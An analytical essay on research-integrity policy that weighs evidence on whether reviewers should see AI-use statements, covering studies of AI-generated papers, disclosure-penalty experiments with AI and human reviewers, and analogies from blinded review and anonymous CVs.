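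Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers to the question and knew that an AI had written the papers. Their verdict can be checked against that of an AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and a review form when an agent sent it a draft. Kirgis and colleagues report that this reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. They acknowledge that it may reject every paper, but its objections still show that the main faults were visible in the text. The team also searched the logs and code for concealed or misreported experiments and found none in the final papers, so a careful reader can judge work like this without being told that an AI produced it.

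Plagiarism is different because a paper may contain no sign of it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 research documents written by LLMs. Thirty-six were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated on topics the experts knew well. The rest were examples that earlier projects had published to demonstrate their systems, including ten papers from the first version of The AI Scientist. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a one-to-one copy of the method in one or two earlier papers), with 4 for a method largely assembled from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the supposed sources' authors. Counting only cases that those authors confirmed, 24% of the documents scored 4 or 5. The figure rises to 36% if cases where the authors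 could not be reached are included.

None of these documents credited its source, and those that scored 5 had passed an automated plagiarism check. In an earlier experiment, experts rated a mix of human proposals and AI proposals generated by the same method, and they judged the AI ones *more* novel. So what the experts found depended heavily on what they were looking for, and knowing that an LLM had produced an idea gave them a reason to look for borrowing. This is the strongest argument in the evidence for telling reviewers about provenance. But all 50 documents came from LLMs, so we don't know how the 24% compares with what the same suspicious experts would have found in 50 proposals by doctoral students.

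### AI work that experts rated highly

Some AI-generated work has done well. Besides The AI Scientist's workshop paper, Kirgis and colleagues list a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology. Intology says the paper was accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer its reviewers. An OpenAI model also produced a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture of Paul Erdős, and mathematicians verified and praised it. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, has said he learns from some other AI-generated proofs and enjoys reading them.

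Successes like these prove that some AI-generated papers are good, which refutes any argument that treats them all as worthless. They don't show how common the good papers are, because a developer can submit many and announce only the one that gets in. Chance also plays a large part in acceptance. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

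A randomised trial avoids the selection problem, though the one described in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) tested only abstracts, not the experiments behind them. In a simulated peer review, people edited abstracts written by humans or by AI, and reviewers decided whether to accept them. The source of an abstract made no significant difference to the decisions, but the extent of meaningful editing did, and carefully edited AI abstracts fared as well as human ones or better. This weakens the idea that AI text itself puts reviewers off, and suggests that the care people take with AI text may matter more than whether they used it.

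### Why AI-heavy papers do worse

Carelessness could explain much of the quality gap between AI-heavy papers and others. A researcher in a hurry to publish may run thin experiments and also let a chatbot write them up. AI text and weak results would then go together even if AI didn't affect the quality of the research.

At the interpretability workshop, papers with a single author and papers by people who were first author on several submissions contained more AI text than average. The share of papers with a single author grew from about 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Gartenberg and colleagues found a larger rise in AI writing at business schools that had changed their publishing habits after 2005, when a widely used list of approved journals appeared. They read this as an effect of rewarding academics for the number of papers they publish. They also found that newcomers to the journal and teams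 at institutions outside English-speaking countries used AI most, so some of the gap may come from inexperience or from subject matter less familiar to the journal's editors.

An editor who only wants to predict which papers are weak may not care whether AI use causes the weakness. If hurried authors use more AI, AI text is evidence of hurry. The cause matters once the editor knows more about the paper, because AI text would add little to the evidence from full code, sensible controls and a candid account of failed runs. A rule that marks down every paper that used AI would still penalise careful authors, and it would stop working as they took up the same tools.

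AI detectors measure wording and cannot tell who did the research. A paper may score high because a chatbot rewrote the draft, even if a chemist ran every experiment by hand, while a paper that a person wrote about a study done entirely by an agent will score low. At the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, 28.2% of 969 submissions scored 100%, which NeurIPS explained means substantial AI use in many parts of the text, not that AI wrote all of it. Detectors also make mistakes. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) puts Pangram's error at about 3% for human-written reviews that AI had polished.

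The venues' figures also don't show what would happen if reviewers saw an AI-use statement. infoDOCKET reports that fewer than a quarter of authors at the AACR's journals disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required it. Those who did may well be more conscientious than the rest. If so, papers with an honest statement could be better on average than papers that a detector flags, and a reviewer who assumed they were equally weak would unfairly penalize the more conscientious authors.

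The biggest problem is that the workshop, *Organization Science*, ICLR and AACR studies all compared AI text with the verdict of the review itself. The question in the worked example was whether provenance still helps predict a paper's quality *after* a reviewer has examined it. If reviewers give AI-heavy papers low scores because of what they read, they can find the weakness without the label. Carrigan quotes the *Organization Science* editors' view that their colleagues probably did not recognise the writing as AI-generated and simply judged the manuscripts to be worse. If reviewers did recognise it, the low scores may partly reflect dislike of AI, which would make them poor evidence of quality.

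To find out what the label adds, somebody would have to follow papers with the same review scores after the decision and check whether the AI-generated ones turned out to contain more errors or failed to replicate more often. The plagiarism study comes closest, because its experts looked for a problem that ordinary reviewers had missed. The overlapping data in The AI Scientist's workshop paper and the empty proofs in the SODA submission are single cases of the same kind. They justify a suspicion that AI-generated papers have more faults than their scores suggest, but nobody can yet measure the difference.

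### Base rates that go out of date

Even a good estimate would not last long. The studies concern quite different AI systems.

| Evidence | AI systems concerned | How the study identified AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Models that authors could use up to June 2024 | Wording of abstracts, compared with GPT-3.5's |
| Gupta and Pruthi | Mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Known from the start |
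| Emi | Models in use before the ICLR 2026 deadline | Wording of full papers |
| Gartenberg and colleagues | Everything from the first ChatGPT to early 2026 | Wording of abstracts |
| Interpretability workshop | Models in use up to mid-2026 | Wording of full papers |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Known from the start |

A reviewer who relied on the preprint study in October 2026 would be using evidence about models more than two years old. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that later models may amplify, alter or reverse their findings. The *Organization Science* figures pool five years of submissions, so they average over chatbots that could barely draft a paragraph of theory and agents that can run a regression. Kirgis and colleagues used the far more recent Opus 4.8, but when they published in August they were already planning to repeat their experiment with newer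 models.

Knowing which model wrote a paper would not be enough to judge its quality either. In trial runs on the same two questions, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning skimmed the literature and wrote papers so hard to read that the team did not send them to the original authors. With reasoning set to extra-high, the same model wrote better and reviewed the literature well enough to impress both experts. The proportion of sound papers depends on settings like this one, which few AI-use statements are likely to mention.

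The share of AI-generated papers that are good could fall even as models improve, if better agents bring in unchecked papers faster than carefully checked ones. At a given journal, this base rate depends as much on who submits as on the software they use, and either can change within a single reviewing season.

### Yes or no, or a full account

As more authors use AI, a yes-or-no label becomes less informative. Leysen and colleagues sorted 159 ICLR statements, and all of them reported some use of AI, so such a label could not have distinguished between those papers.

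The amount of AI use is a better guide to quality than whether AI was used at all. The *Organization Science* manuscripts with an AI score between 15% and 30% did slightly better than the rest, while those above 30% did much worse. A label that said only "AI used" would group the two together and lead reviewers to mark down lightly assisted manuscripts, which the data do not support. Even so, the percentage of AI text is a crude description of how AI was used.

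An account of which tasks the AI did would probably be even more useful, because AI systems are worse at some tasks than others. The evidence from Opus 4.8 suggests that a reviewer has little reason to worry if an agent set up the computing environment and ran experiments the authors had designed, but more reason if it chose the datasets or decided when a hypothesis had failed. If the central idea came from an LLM, the plagiarism study gives reviewers a reason to search for earlier papers with the same method. That search would be mostly wasted on a paper in which AI only debugged code. No study has yet compared the detail in authors' statements with the quality of their papers, so this is an inference from how the systems fail.

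A list of tasks would still leave out how much work people did on the output afterwards, which mattered most in the abstract trial. If an author reports that an agent selected the test data and that nobody compared the selection with any alternative, the reviewer knows where the paper is most likely to be wrong. This information is useful whichever model the agent was running, and the reviewer doesn't need to know the base rate to use it.

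## Do reviewers rate the same paper lower when told that AI produced it?

An AI-use statement can also lead a reviewer to lower a paper's rating without checking anything. A drop caused by the statement alone is called a disclosure penalty, and researchers can measure it by giving reviewers the same paper with different statements. Leysen and colleagues have done this for AI reviewers. For human reviewers, the evidence comes mostly from studies in which people rated essays, news and abstracts.

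### Six AI reviewers

Leysen and colleagues used 150 of the 160 ICLR 2027 submissions whose AI-use statements they had read. They replaced each statement with new versions, one for each level of their scale: no AI, writing, code, research help, agent and AI author. In the agent version, the authors reported that AI tools had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, and that they themselves had reviewed each step and took responsibility. Three further agent versions named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

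Six AI reviewers filled in a shortened ICLR review form, with an overall rating from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model from TypeSafe AI that gives a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. The language models gave a rating straight away in one setting and wrote a review first in the other. Each reviewer read each of its assigned versions twice, which made 23,652 reviews in all.

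Leysen and colleagues found no evidence of a penalty when a statement said that AI had helped with writing, code or research. Average ratings under these statements ranged from 0.07 points below the no-AI version to 0.13 above it. No 95% confidence interval extended more than 0.21 points below it, so any penalty for such help is probably no more than about a fifth of a point. The table gives the average change, in points, for the two statements in which AI did more.

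| Reviewer | Agent, rating alone | Agent, after a review | AI author, rating alone | AI author, after a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | – | −2.42 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

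Every reviewer gave significantly lower ratings to papers with an AI author. With the agent statement, only Jev, Sonnet and Argon gave significantly lower ratings after Leysen and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. When asked only for a rating, Argon rated 44 papers lower and 8 higher, while Sonnet rated 20 lower and 2 higher. An AI author lowered Flash's ratings the most, from an average of about 8 (accept) to about 4 (borderline reject). When Flash wrote a review first, it lowered its ratings by only half a point.

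### How a small penalty can reject many papers or few

To find out how often these penalties would lead to rejection, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer rates every paper and the best 27.4% are accepted, as at ICLR 2026. They started with a statement of no AI use on every paper, then switched one accepted paper at a time to the agent statement and left its competitors unchanged. Because the reviewer is inconsistent, some accepted papers would be rejected on a second reading even with the same statement, so the team counted these rejections and subtracted them from the total.

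In the settings with a significant penalty, reporting an agent raised the share of accepted papers that were no longer accepted by 8 to 18 percentage points. These estimates are imprecise. Sonnet's 18-point increase, for example, has a confidence interval of 7 to 33 points.

The average penalty predicts these losses poorly. Argon lowered scores by 0.48 points on average and rejected 16 percentage points more of its accepted papers, while Sonnet lowered them by only 0.19 and rejected 18 points more. As an invented example, suppose a venue accepts 27 of 100 papers and its review form has steps of two points. An average fall of 0.2 might mean that one paper in ten drops a whole step and the other nine keep their ratings. If the ten papers that drop would all have been rejected anyway, the penalty changes no decisions. If all ten are among the accepted papers and one step puts each below the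 acceptance threshold, disclosure would cause 10 of the 27 accepted papers (37%) to be rejected.

A small penalty can push more papers below the cut-off when ratings are on a finer scale. Jev's probabilities can be averaged into an expected rating that falls between the steps of the form. The agent statement lowered this expected rating for 144 of the 150 papers, by 0.44 points on average. Many accepted papers were only just above the cut-off, so a further 77% of accepted papers lost their place when an agent was reported. When Leysen and colleagues used Jev's most likely rating from the same reviews, the figure was 13%. No conference form lets one reviewer give a rating between the steps, but a program that ranks submissions could easily use one, and an average over several reviewers is also finer than any single score.

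The effect also depends on how consistent the reviewer is and how many other authors disclose. If a paper would have failed on a second reading even without the statement, its failure can't be attributed to the statement. If all authors reported an agent and their papers lost the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same. In the simulation, only one author at a time reported an agent, which is the worst case for that author.

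### Should an AI reviewer see the statement?

Leysen and colleagues call their study preliminary. They used one wording for each level of AI use, so a reviewer may have reacted to the wording as well as the level. Their agent statement was more explicit than most real ones. The AI-author statement was the only report of AI use in which the authors did not take responsibility for the paper, which could explain part of the penalty. The language models ran at low reasoning effort, and none came from OpenAI. The reviewers also disagreed about the papers themselves. When asked only for a rating, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 99% of them at least a weak accept, while Haiku did so for 7%. A real conference combines several reviews and an area chair's judgement, so the simulated rejections don't predict rejections at ICLR. Leysen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 helped design the experiments, wrote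 the code and drafted the paper, and that they reviewed every step.

They make two recommendations to venues that let AI systems rate papers. The first is to test whether the statement changes decisions under the venue's own procedure, which is affordable, since all 23,652 reviews in their study cost about $1,380 at list prices. The second is to consider requiring the statement from authors but hiding it from the AI reviewer. This is sensible advice as long as a venue can't tell in advance whether its reviewer will take off nothing or four points for the statement.

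AI reviewers can still recognise AI-written text when the statement is withheld. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared 8 one-page research proposals by scientists with 24 by AI systems from 2025. Without being told which were which, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 correctly identified the origin of all 32 and scored the AI-written ones about a point higher out of five. An AI reviewer might therefore favour text that reads like AI's while marking down authors who admit to using an agent. Hiding the statement would remove only the penalty for admitting it.

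The preference for AI text may not hold everywhere. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) studied more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Reviews written with an LLM's help were lenient towards weak papers, whether or not an LLM had helped write the papers. This leniency explained most of the reviews' apparent preference for LLM-assisted papers, which largely disappeared in comparisons of papers of similar quality.

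### Human readers of essays, stories and news

People often rate a text lower once they learn that AI helped to produce it, and the drop is largest when AI wrote the content. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had 786 online workers rate short essays and stories. Other workers had written these alone, with ChatGPT as an editor, or with ChatGPT producing the first draft. The researchers told only some raters how the writer had used AI. When ChatGPT had written the draft, raters who knew this gave significantly lower ratings to both essays and stories. Telling raters that the writer had worked alone made no clear difference.

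People also often disagreed more about a text when they knew how AI had contributed. Those who were confident in their own writing lowered their ratings more after disclosure. The share of texts with an AI draft fell among the top-ranked essays, but not among the top-ranked stories. The texts were produced with GPT-3.5, so the size of the effect may be a poor guide to how readers in 2026 would react, since they have far more experience with such tools.

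More recent work on creative writing suggests that the penalty persists. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports finding it across different kinds of text and despite several attempts to reduce it. According to a magazine account, *The authenticity penalty*, the research included 16 experiments with more than 27,000 participants, and readers rated the writing lower because it seemed less authentic. That result transfers poorly to peer review, because the reviewer of a chemistry paper is judging whether the reaction works, whereas someone reading a poem may reasonably value it more if a person meant it.

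News is closer to science, since readers want it to be accurate. In *Penalizing Transparency?* (2025), Cheong, Guo and colleagues showed 1,970 people the same human-written health article. Some of them also saw a line below it claiming that AI tools had assisted. The line lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, whatever the race or gender of the supposed author. Two language models rated the article 0.11 and 0.13 points lower with the line. About a fifth of the people could not correctly recall afterwards whether they had seen it, so the effect on those who noticed it may be somewhat larger.

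Other experiments measure trust in the author. In 13 experiments that Schilke and Reimann published in 2025, participants trusted people and organisations less when they disclosed AI use, because using AI seemed less legitimate. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) summarises these experiments and one by Rae, in which readers rated writers labelled as AI users lower on qualifications and effort but trusted the quality of the text just as much. If reviewers behaved like Rae's readers, they could think less of the authors without scoring their papers lower.

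### Human readers of scientific work

Akpinar and colleagues ran one of the few disclosure experiments on scientific text. They asked 69 people, most of them with a doctorate or working towards one, to judge abstracts of machine-learning papers in three versions: the human original, the original edited by an LLM, and one that an LLM wrote from the paper. They told about half the readers which version they had. The others had to guess, and recognised only 3 of the 33 LLM-written abstracts.

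The informed readers rated all three kinds of abstract higher than the guessing readers did, so Leysen and colleagues interpret this as no penalty. But the LLM-written abstracts gained least. On a trust scale from −2 to 2, the guessing readers gave them an average of 0.51 and the human originals 0.38, while the informed readers gave them 0.54 and the originals 0.78. With so few readers, this reversal could be due to chance. If it is real, it amounts to a penalty at any venue with limited places, because a paper that gains less than its competitors falls in the ranking. The informed readers did not dislike AI help in general, since they picked the LLM-edited version 55% of the time when choosing among all three.

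The readers who had to guess were also not much like ordinary reviewers, because the task invited them to look for signs of AI. Many did so in their comments, while informed readers wrote more about missing numbers and unclear results. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that uncertainty draws attention away from merit. This is an argument for telling reviewers, at least when they already suspect AI, but it is weaker for reviewers who would not have thought about AI unless asked.

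The abstract-editing trial in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* can't show how an AI label would affect reviewers' decisions, because its 159 reviewers were never told where an abstract came from. The experimenters withheld the source to keep beliefs about AI out of the decisions. Only the people who edited the abstracts sometimes knew it. Reviewers accepted 77% of the AI-generated abstracts whose editors knew the source and 71% of those whose editors did not, a difference that could be due to chance. For human-written abstracts, the figures were 74% and 73%.

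Liu and colleagues also had four senior scientists guess whether a human or AI had written each physics proposal before scoring it. They guessed correctly about three-quarters of the time, yet gave human-written proposals an average of 3.52 out of five and AI-written ones 3.51. Suspecting that AI had written a proposal evidently did not make them score it much lower, though only eight proposals were by humans.

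Sharma and colleagues come closest to ordinary peer review because they used real review scores. They estimated from word frequencies whether an LLM had helped to write each paper. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, people who wrote their reviews without detectable LLM help gave LLM-assisted papers an average score of 4.15 and other papers 5.12. To compare papers of similar quality, they used the rating from one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality. Among papers that this reviewer had rated 3 or lower, the other human reviewers scored the LLM-assisted ones about a point lower than the rest. Among papers rated 8 or higher, there was almost no difference. They conclude that human reviewers penalise weak LLM-assisted papers but not strong ones.

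The gap may instead arise because LLM-assisted papers are weaker on average. One review is a noisy measure of quality, and an average paper can get a 3 from a harsh reviewer. If LLM-assisted papers are weaker on average, one that gets a 3 is more likely to deserve it, and other reviewers would score it lower even if they never thought about AI. This would not explain why the gap disappears at the top, but only 29 LLM-assisted papers in the sample had a set-aside rating of 8 or more. Sharma and colleagues also studied detected AI text, not disclosed AI use, so the reviewers may have been reacting to the style or to faults in the research.

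Leysen and colleagues knew of no experiment in which human reviewers scored the same scientific paper with different AI-use statements, and none seems to have appeared since. Judging by the other evidence, reviewers probably lower their scores little or not at all when AI helped with the writing, and more when AI produced most of the paper, but nobody knows how much more. Reviewers who spend hours on a paper may rely on its label less than online workers who spend three minutes on an essay, but they may also have stronger views about AI in science.

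### Bias or reasonable doubt?

Even a large penalty would not by itself show that reviewers are unfair, because they may have good reason to doubt experiments that an AI planned and ran. Leysen and colleagues consider this objection and reply that their AI reviewers lowered the rating of a paper whose experiments they had just read, without checking anything. They argue that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence, the code and the data, and that lowering the rating for the disclosure alone reflects a bias against certain uses of AI.

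They are right that a reviewer who can check should do so before lowering the rating, but their argument is less convincing when the reviewer can't check. The AI reviewers in the experiment had only the paper, and when asked for a rating alone, they had little way to express doubt except by lowering it. A human reviewer with one free evening and no access to the raw data is in much the same position. If agents make more mistakes that don't show in the finished paper, a reviewer who ignores the agent statement will trust the paper too much. A venue may still prefer to let the editor adjust the rating, but that wouldn't make the reviewers' doubt unreasonable.

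Different ratings for otherwise identical papers don't by themselves show bias, because the reviewers weren't told that anyone had edited the AI-use section. A doctor who changes a diagnosis after reading a forged lab report has been deceived, which is different from being prejudiced. Similarly, the people who read Cheong and colleagues' article were told that AI had assisted with it, when a human had written it, and some of them adjusted their ratings in response to this false information.

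Whether a discount is the right size depends on how often papers with each statement turn out to be sound when they look equally good to the reviewer. For an agent-run paper, the correct discount is

P(sound | what the reviewer has read, no AI) − P(sound | what the reviewer has read, agent).

Suppose that 60% of papers that read as well as this one are sound when no AI was involved, and 50% when an agent ran the experiments. A reviewer who lowers the estimate from 60% to 50% is right. One who lowers it to 30% overreacts, and one who leaves it at 60% is too trusting. An experiment with identical papers would measure reductions of 10, 30 and 0 points but could not be used to determine which was correct, because the experimenters assigned the statements about AI use themselves and so removed any link between those statements and soundness. For the same reason, null results don't establish that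 reviewers were right to leave their ratings unchanged. If papers made with AI research help contain more hidden faults, those reviewers were mistaken.

These experiments can still expose discounts that no base rate would justify. Flash took 4.12 points off for an AI author when it answered immediately and 0.51 when it wrote a review first. The papers and the statement were the same both times, so at least one of these discounts must be badly wrong. Jev's expected rating fell by 0.73 when the agent was ChatGPT but by only 0.32 when it was Claude. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Jev had evidence that ChatGPT was a much worse researcher, which could have justified the difference. Leysen and colleagues also cite work by Saraf and others in which an AI judge's scores changed depending on which model was named as the author, regardless of which model had written the text.

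Some penalties also apply to qualities that a reader can see directly. Li and colleagues' raters gave AI-drafted texts lower marks for organisation as well as originality. A reader may not recognise a borrowed idea, so originality is partly hidden, but a rater can judge the organisation of a 250-word essay just by reading it, without knowing who drafted it. Lower marks for organisation therefore look like bias. Leysen and colleagues' form would allow the same comparison because it asks for separate scores for soundness and presentation, but they report penalties only for the overall rating. If an agent statement lowered the soundness score but not the presentation score, that would be consistent with reasonable doubt about the experiments. If it lowered both equally, such doubt would be unlikely to explain the whole penalty.

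### An experiment that could tell them apart

To find out whether reviewers are right to rate papers lower for AI use, researchers would need to know how each paper was produced and whether it is sound. They could take a random sample of submissions, including those that a venue later rejects, and use logs and interviews to establish how the authors had used AI. Independent checkers who did not know this would then rerun the code, go through the proofs or repeat the experiments. Some reviewers would score each paper with its true AI-use statement and others without it.

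Comparing how often agent-run and human-run papers with the same blind score were sound would show how much reviewers should take off. The difference between labelled and blind scores would show how much they did take off. Their doubt would have been useful if those who saw the statement were better at telling sound papers from unsound ones, though they could still have taken off too much. If they gave lower scores but were no better at telling the papers apart, that would be strong evidence of bias.

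Such a study would require checking many papers. Suppose that among papers with the same blind score, 60% of the human-run ones and 50% of the agent-run ones are sound. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the checkers would need nearly 400 papers of each kind. Detecting a difference twice as large would take about a quarter as many.

An easier experiment could test reviewers' judgement without measuring the real base rate. Researchers could plant known errors in some papers, tell reviewers how often papers with each statement contained one, and see whether scores changed by the amount those rates justified. They should also record which files reviewers opened. If an agent statement led reviewers to check the code, they might find the errors and confirm that the other papers were sound. The average rating could then stay the same while decisions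 improved.

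## Who is treated unfairly if provenance is shown, and who if it is hidden?

If reviewers know that a paper was produced with AI, they could mark it down because other AI-generated papers are unsound. Even if the penalty is right on average, it is unfair to an author whose paper is sound. Hiding provenance would prevent this, but reviewers might then spend hours on papers that no human had read and have less time for everyone else's. Journals and conferences faced a similar choice when they decided whether reviewers should see authors' names, and several experiments have tested what difference the names make.

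### What reviewers do with a famous name

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly split the program committee into two halves and let only one half see authors' names and affiliations. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each half. The researchers then estimated how likely a reviewer who saw the names was to give a positive score, accounting for the two blinded reviewers' ratings of the same paper. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive score by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. For a paper with a 30% chance of a positive score, a multiplier of 2.10 raises the chance to 47%.

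The two blinded reviewers of each paper agreed only weakly (their quality scores had a correlation of 0.38), so their average score is a rough measure of the paper's quality. If famous authors' papers are better than these averages suggest, reviewers who saw the names may have been partly right to score those papers higher. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

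In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) gave every reviewer the same manuscript, written by two members of the team. One was Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and the other was Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. The editor of a finance journal sent out 3,299 invitations to review it, and 534 people wrote reports. Some saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some neither. Among reviewers whose invitation had named no author, 65% recommended rejection when they saw Inoua's name, 48% when they saw no name, and 23% when they saw Smith's.

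A laureate's record is some evidence about his next paper, so a reviewer who trusts Smith's paper more is not necessarily wrong. But reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks to the paper's organisation and its figures and tables, which anyone can judge by looking. Huber and colleagues compare this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing raises people's ratings of everything else.

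Names also affected who agreed to review. Of the people who replied to an invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who accepted knowing Inoua was the author then judged the paper more leniently than those who found out later. This reduced Inoua's disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review enough that it was no longer statistically significant. The same might happen if an invitation to review mentioned AI use.

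### When hiding information hurts the people it should protect

A French experiment on anonymous CVs shows how blinding can backfire. In 2006 France passed a law requiring larger firms to use them, but the government never enforced it and tried a voluntary scheme instead. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated that scheme in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, and the research network J-PAL describes it in *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. The public employment service invited firms with more than fifty employees to take part, and 62% agreed. For each vacancy, an agent chose suitable applicants, and a random draw determined whether the firm received their CVs with or without names, addresses, ages and similar details.

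The researchers followed 1,268 applicants and compared minority applicants, meaning those from immigrant families or deprived neighbourhoods, with the rest. Minority applicants were 2.4 percentage points less likely to get an interview when firms could see personal details, and 13 points less likely when firms could not. The hiring gap also widened by 3.7 points. According to The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, minority applicants' chance of an interview fell from one in ten to one in 22, while other applicants' chance rose from one in eight to one in six.

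Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. The firms that volunteered were already unusually willing to interview minority applicants, and anonymous CVs stopped them from doing so deliberately. Anonymity also removed the context for weaknesses that remained visible. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that minority applicants had more gaps in their work histories, and that these firms seemed readier to overlook a gap when they knew the applicant was from a minority. The government dropped the policy in 2015. A compulsory scheme might have worked better because it would have included firms that discriminated against minority applicants.

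Something similar could happen to authors who use AI for language. Suppose a chemist designs and runs all her own experiments, writes the paper in Portuguese and has AI translate it. If the journal removes her statement that AI only translated the paper, a reviewer may notice that the text reads like a chatbot's and wonder whether the experiments came from one too. In the experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, readers who had to guess where an abstract came from looked for signs of AI, and they gave lower ratings than readers who knew. Blinding could therefore harm the chemist if her reviewers, like the French firms, would have been lenient with a full explanation, and it would help her only if they would have held even the translation against her.

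### Is AI use like an author's name?

A journal can remove the author's name without removing any of the research, but hiding AI use sometimes means removing part of the method. If a language model sorted 5,000 interview transcripts into categories, the reviewer needs to know which model did it, what instructions it received and how often it agreed with a human coder. If the paper said only "we sorted the transcripts", nobody could reproduce the study from it. But whether a model or a colleague corrected the grammar is as irrelevant to the result as the author's name.

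A venue that wants provenance-blind review can apply it only to AI use that isn't part of the method. In the ICLR sample, 61 of the 159 statements reported only such uses (writing, formatting, figures and literature searches). Other uses are harder to classify. When an agent writes the analysis code, the code is part of the method, but a reviewer who has the code can check it without knowing who wrote it. But if an agent decides which failed runs to leave out, reviewers can learn of this only from an account of the process.

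Names and AI use also affect agreement between reviewers differently. Information Matters' *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* describes a study in which hiding names reduced bias less than its researchers had hoped and increased disagreement between reviewers. A famous name may give reviewers a shared reason to score a paper highly, whether or not the paper deserves it. Knowing about AI use seems more likely to divide them, since online workers who rated essays and stories often disagreed more when they knew how AI had contributed.

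Li suggests two reasons why reviewers might react badly to an author's disclosure. A reviewer may treat the use of AI as evidence that the author is lazy or incompetent. Another may object to AI itself, because of its effects on education or academic work, and mark the paper down for using it. Either reaction may have nothing to do with whether the paper is sound. If only some reviewers react this way, an honest author's chance of publication will depend partly on which reviewers the paper gets.

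### Judging a paper by its group

Even reviewers without these prejudices may treat an individual unfairly. In the earlier worked example, a journal receives 100 human-led and 100 AI-generated papers and reviews them lightly. Eight sound and 27 unsound AI-generated papers pass, and a journal that can see provenance should reject all 35. The researchers who submitted the eight sound papers have a good complaint. They may have checked every line the AI produced, and their papers passed review, yet the journal rejected them because other people submitted unsound AI-generated papers.

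People raise the same objection when an employer rejects every applicant from a neighbourhood with a high crime rate. The rate may be accurate, but it would be the same whether or not this applicant was honest, and the applicant cannot change it. The objection is even stronger for race or sex, which people do not choose and which others have long used as a reason to mistreat them.

Authors choose their tools, which weakens the objection. An insurer that charges motorcyclists more than car drivers doesn't seem to wrong careful motorcyclists, who knew the risks when they bought a motorcycle. Likewise, an author who lets an AI agent run an analysis has accepted a risk of hidden errors and could have run it by hand. But the chemist who writes in a second language has less choice than a native speaker. Researchers without assistants may also depend on AI for work that a richer group can give to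 people.

The larger problem is that the label "AI-generated" doesn't show how much the author chose to check, which matters most. It covers both an author who checked every step and one who read nothing. A reviewer who marks a paper down because an agent was involved is responding mostly to what other authors did, rather than to something this author failed to do, such as comparing the agent's test data with an alternative.

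A journal that hides provenance still judges papers by a group average, but the group is now all submissions. When the two kinds of paper arrive in equal numbers, a journal that can't tell them apart should publish nothing after a light review. The eight careful AI users are no better off, and 24 sound human-led papers now lose their places too. The researchers who wrote those papers have at least as good a complaint as the AI users, since they avoided the risky tool and still lose out because of it.

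If AI-generated papers are rarer, hiding provenance harms readers instead. With 900 human-led papers and 100 AI-generated ones, a journal that can't see provenance should publish everything that passes review, and readers may rely on 27 bad papers that the journal would have rejected if provenance had been shown.

A thorough review prevents most of this unfairness, whether the venue shows provenance or hides it, because nearly all sound papers pass, including those produced with AI. Authors have the most reason to complain about being judged as members of a group when reviewers do little to examine the individual paper.

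### When honesty costs a place

Authors who fully report their AI use are the most at risk of being marked down for it. Suppose a paper has a 27% chance of acceptance if its author says nothing about AI, and a 22% chance if the author discloses that an agent ran the experiments. These numbers are invented, but the drop is close to the largest that Leysen and colleagues found in their simulated conference when AI reviewers used the review form's own rating scale.

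Let *q* be the probability that the venue discovers the concealment and rejects the paper for it, given that it would otherwise have accepted the paper. An author who conceals then has a (1 − *q*) × 27% chance of publication. Concealment pays if

(1 − *q*) × 27% > 22%

which means *q* < 5/27, or about 18.5%. If the venue catches one concealer in ten, concealing gives a 24.3% chance of publication and still beats honesty. If it catches three in ten, the chance drops to 18.9% and honesty is the better policy.

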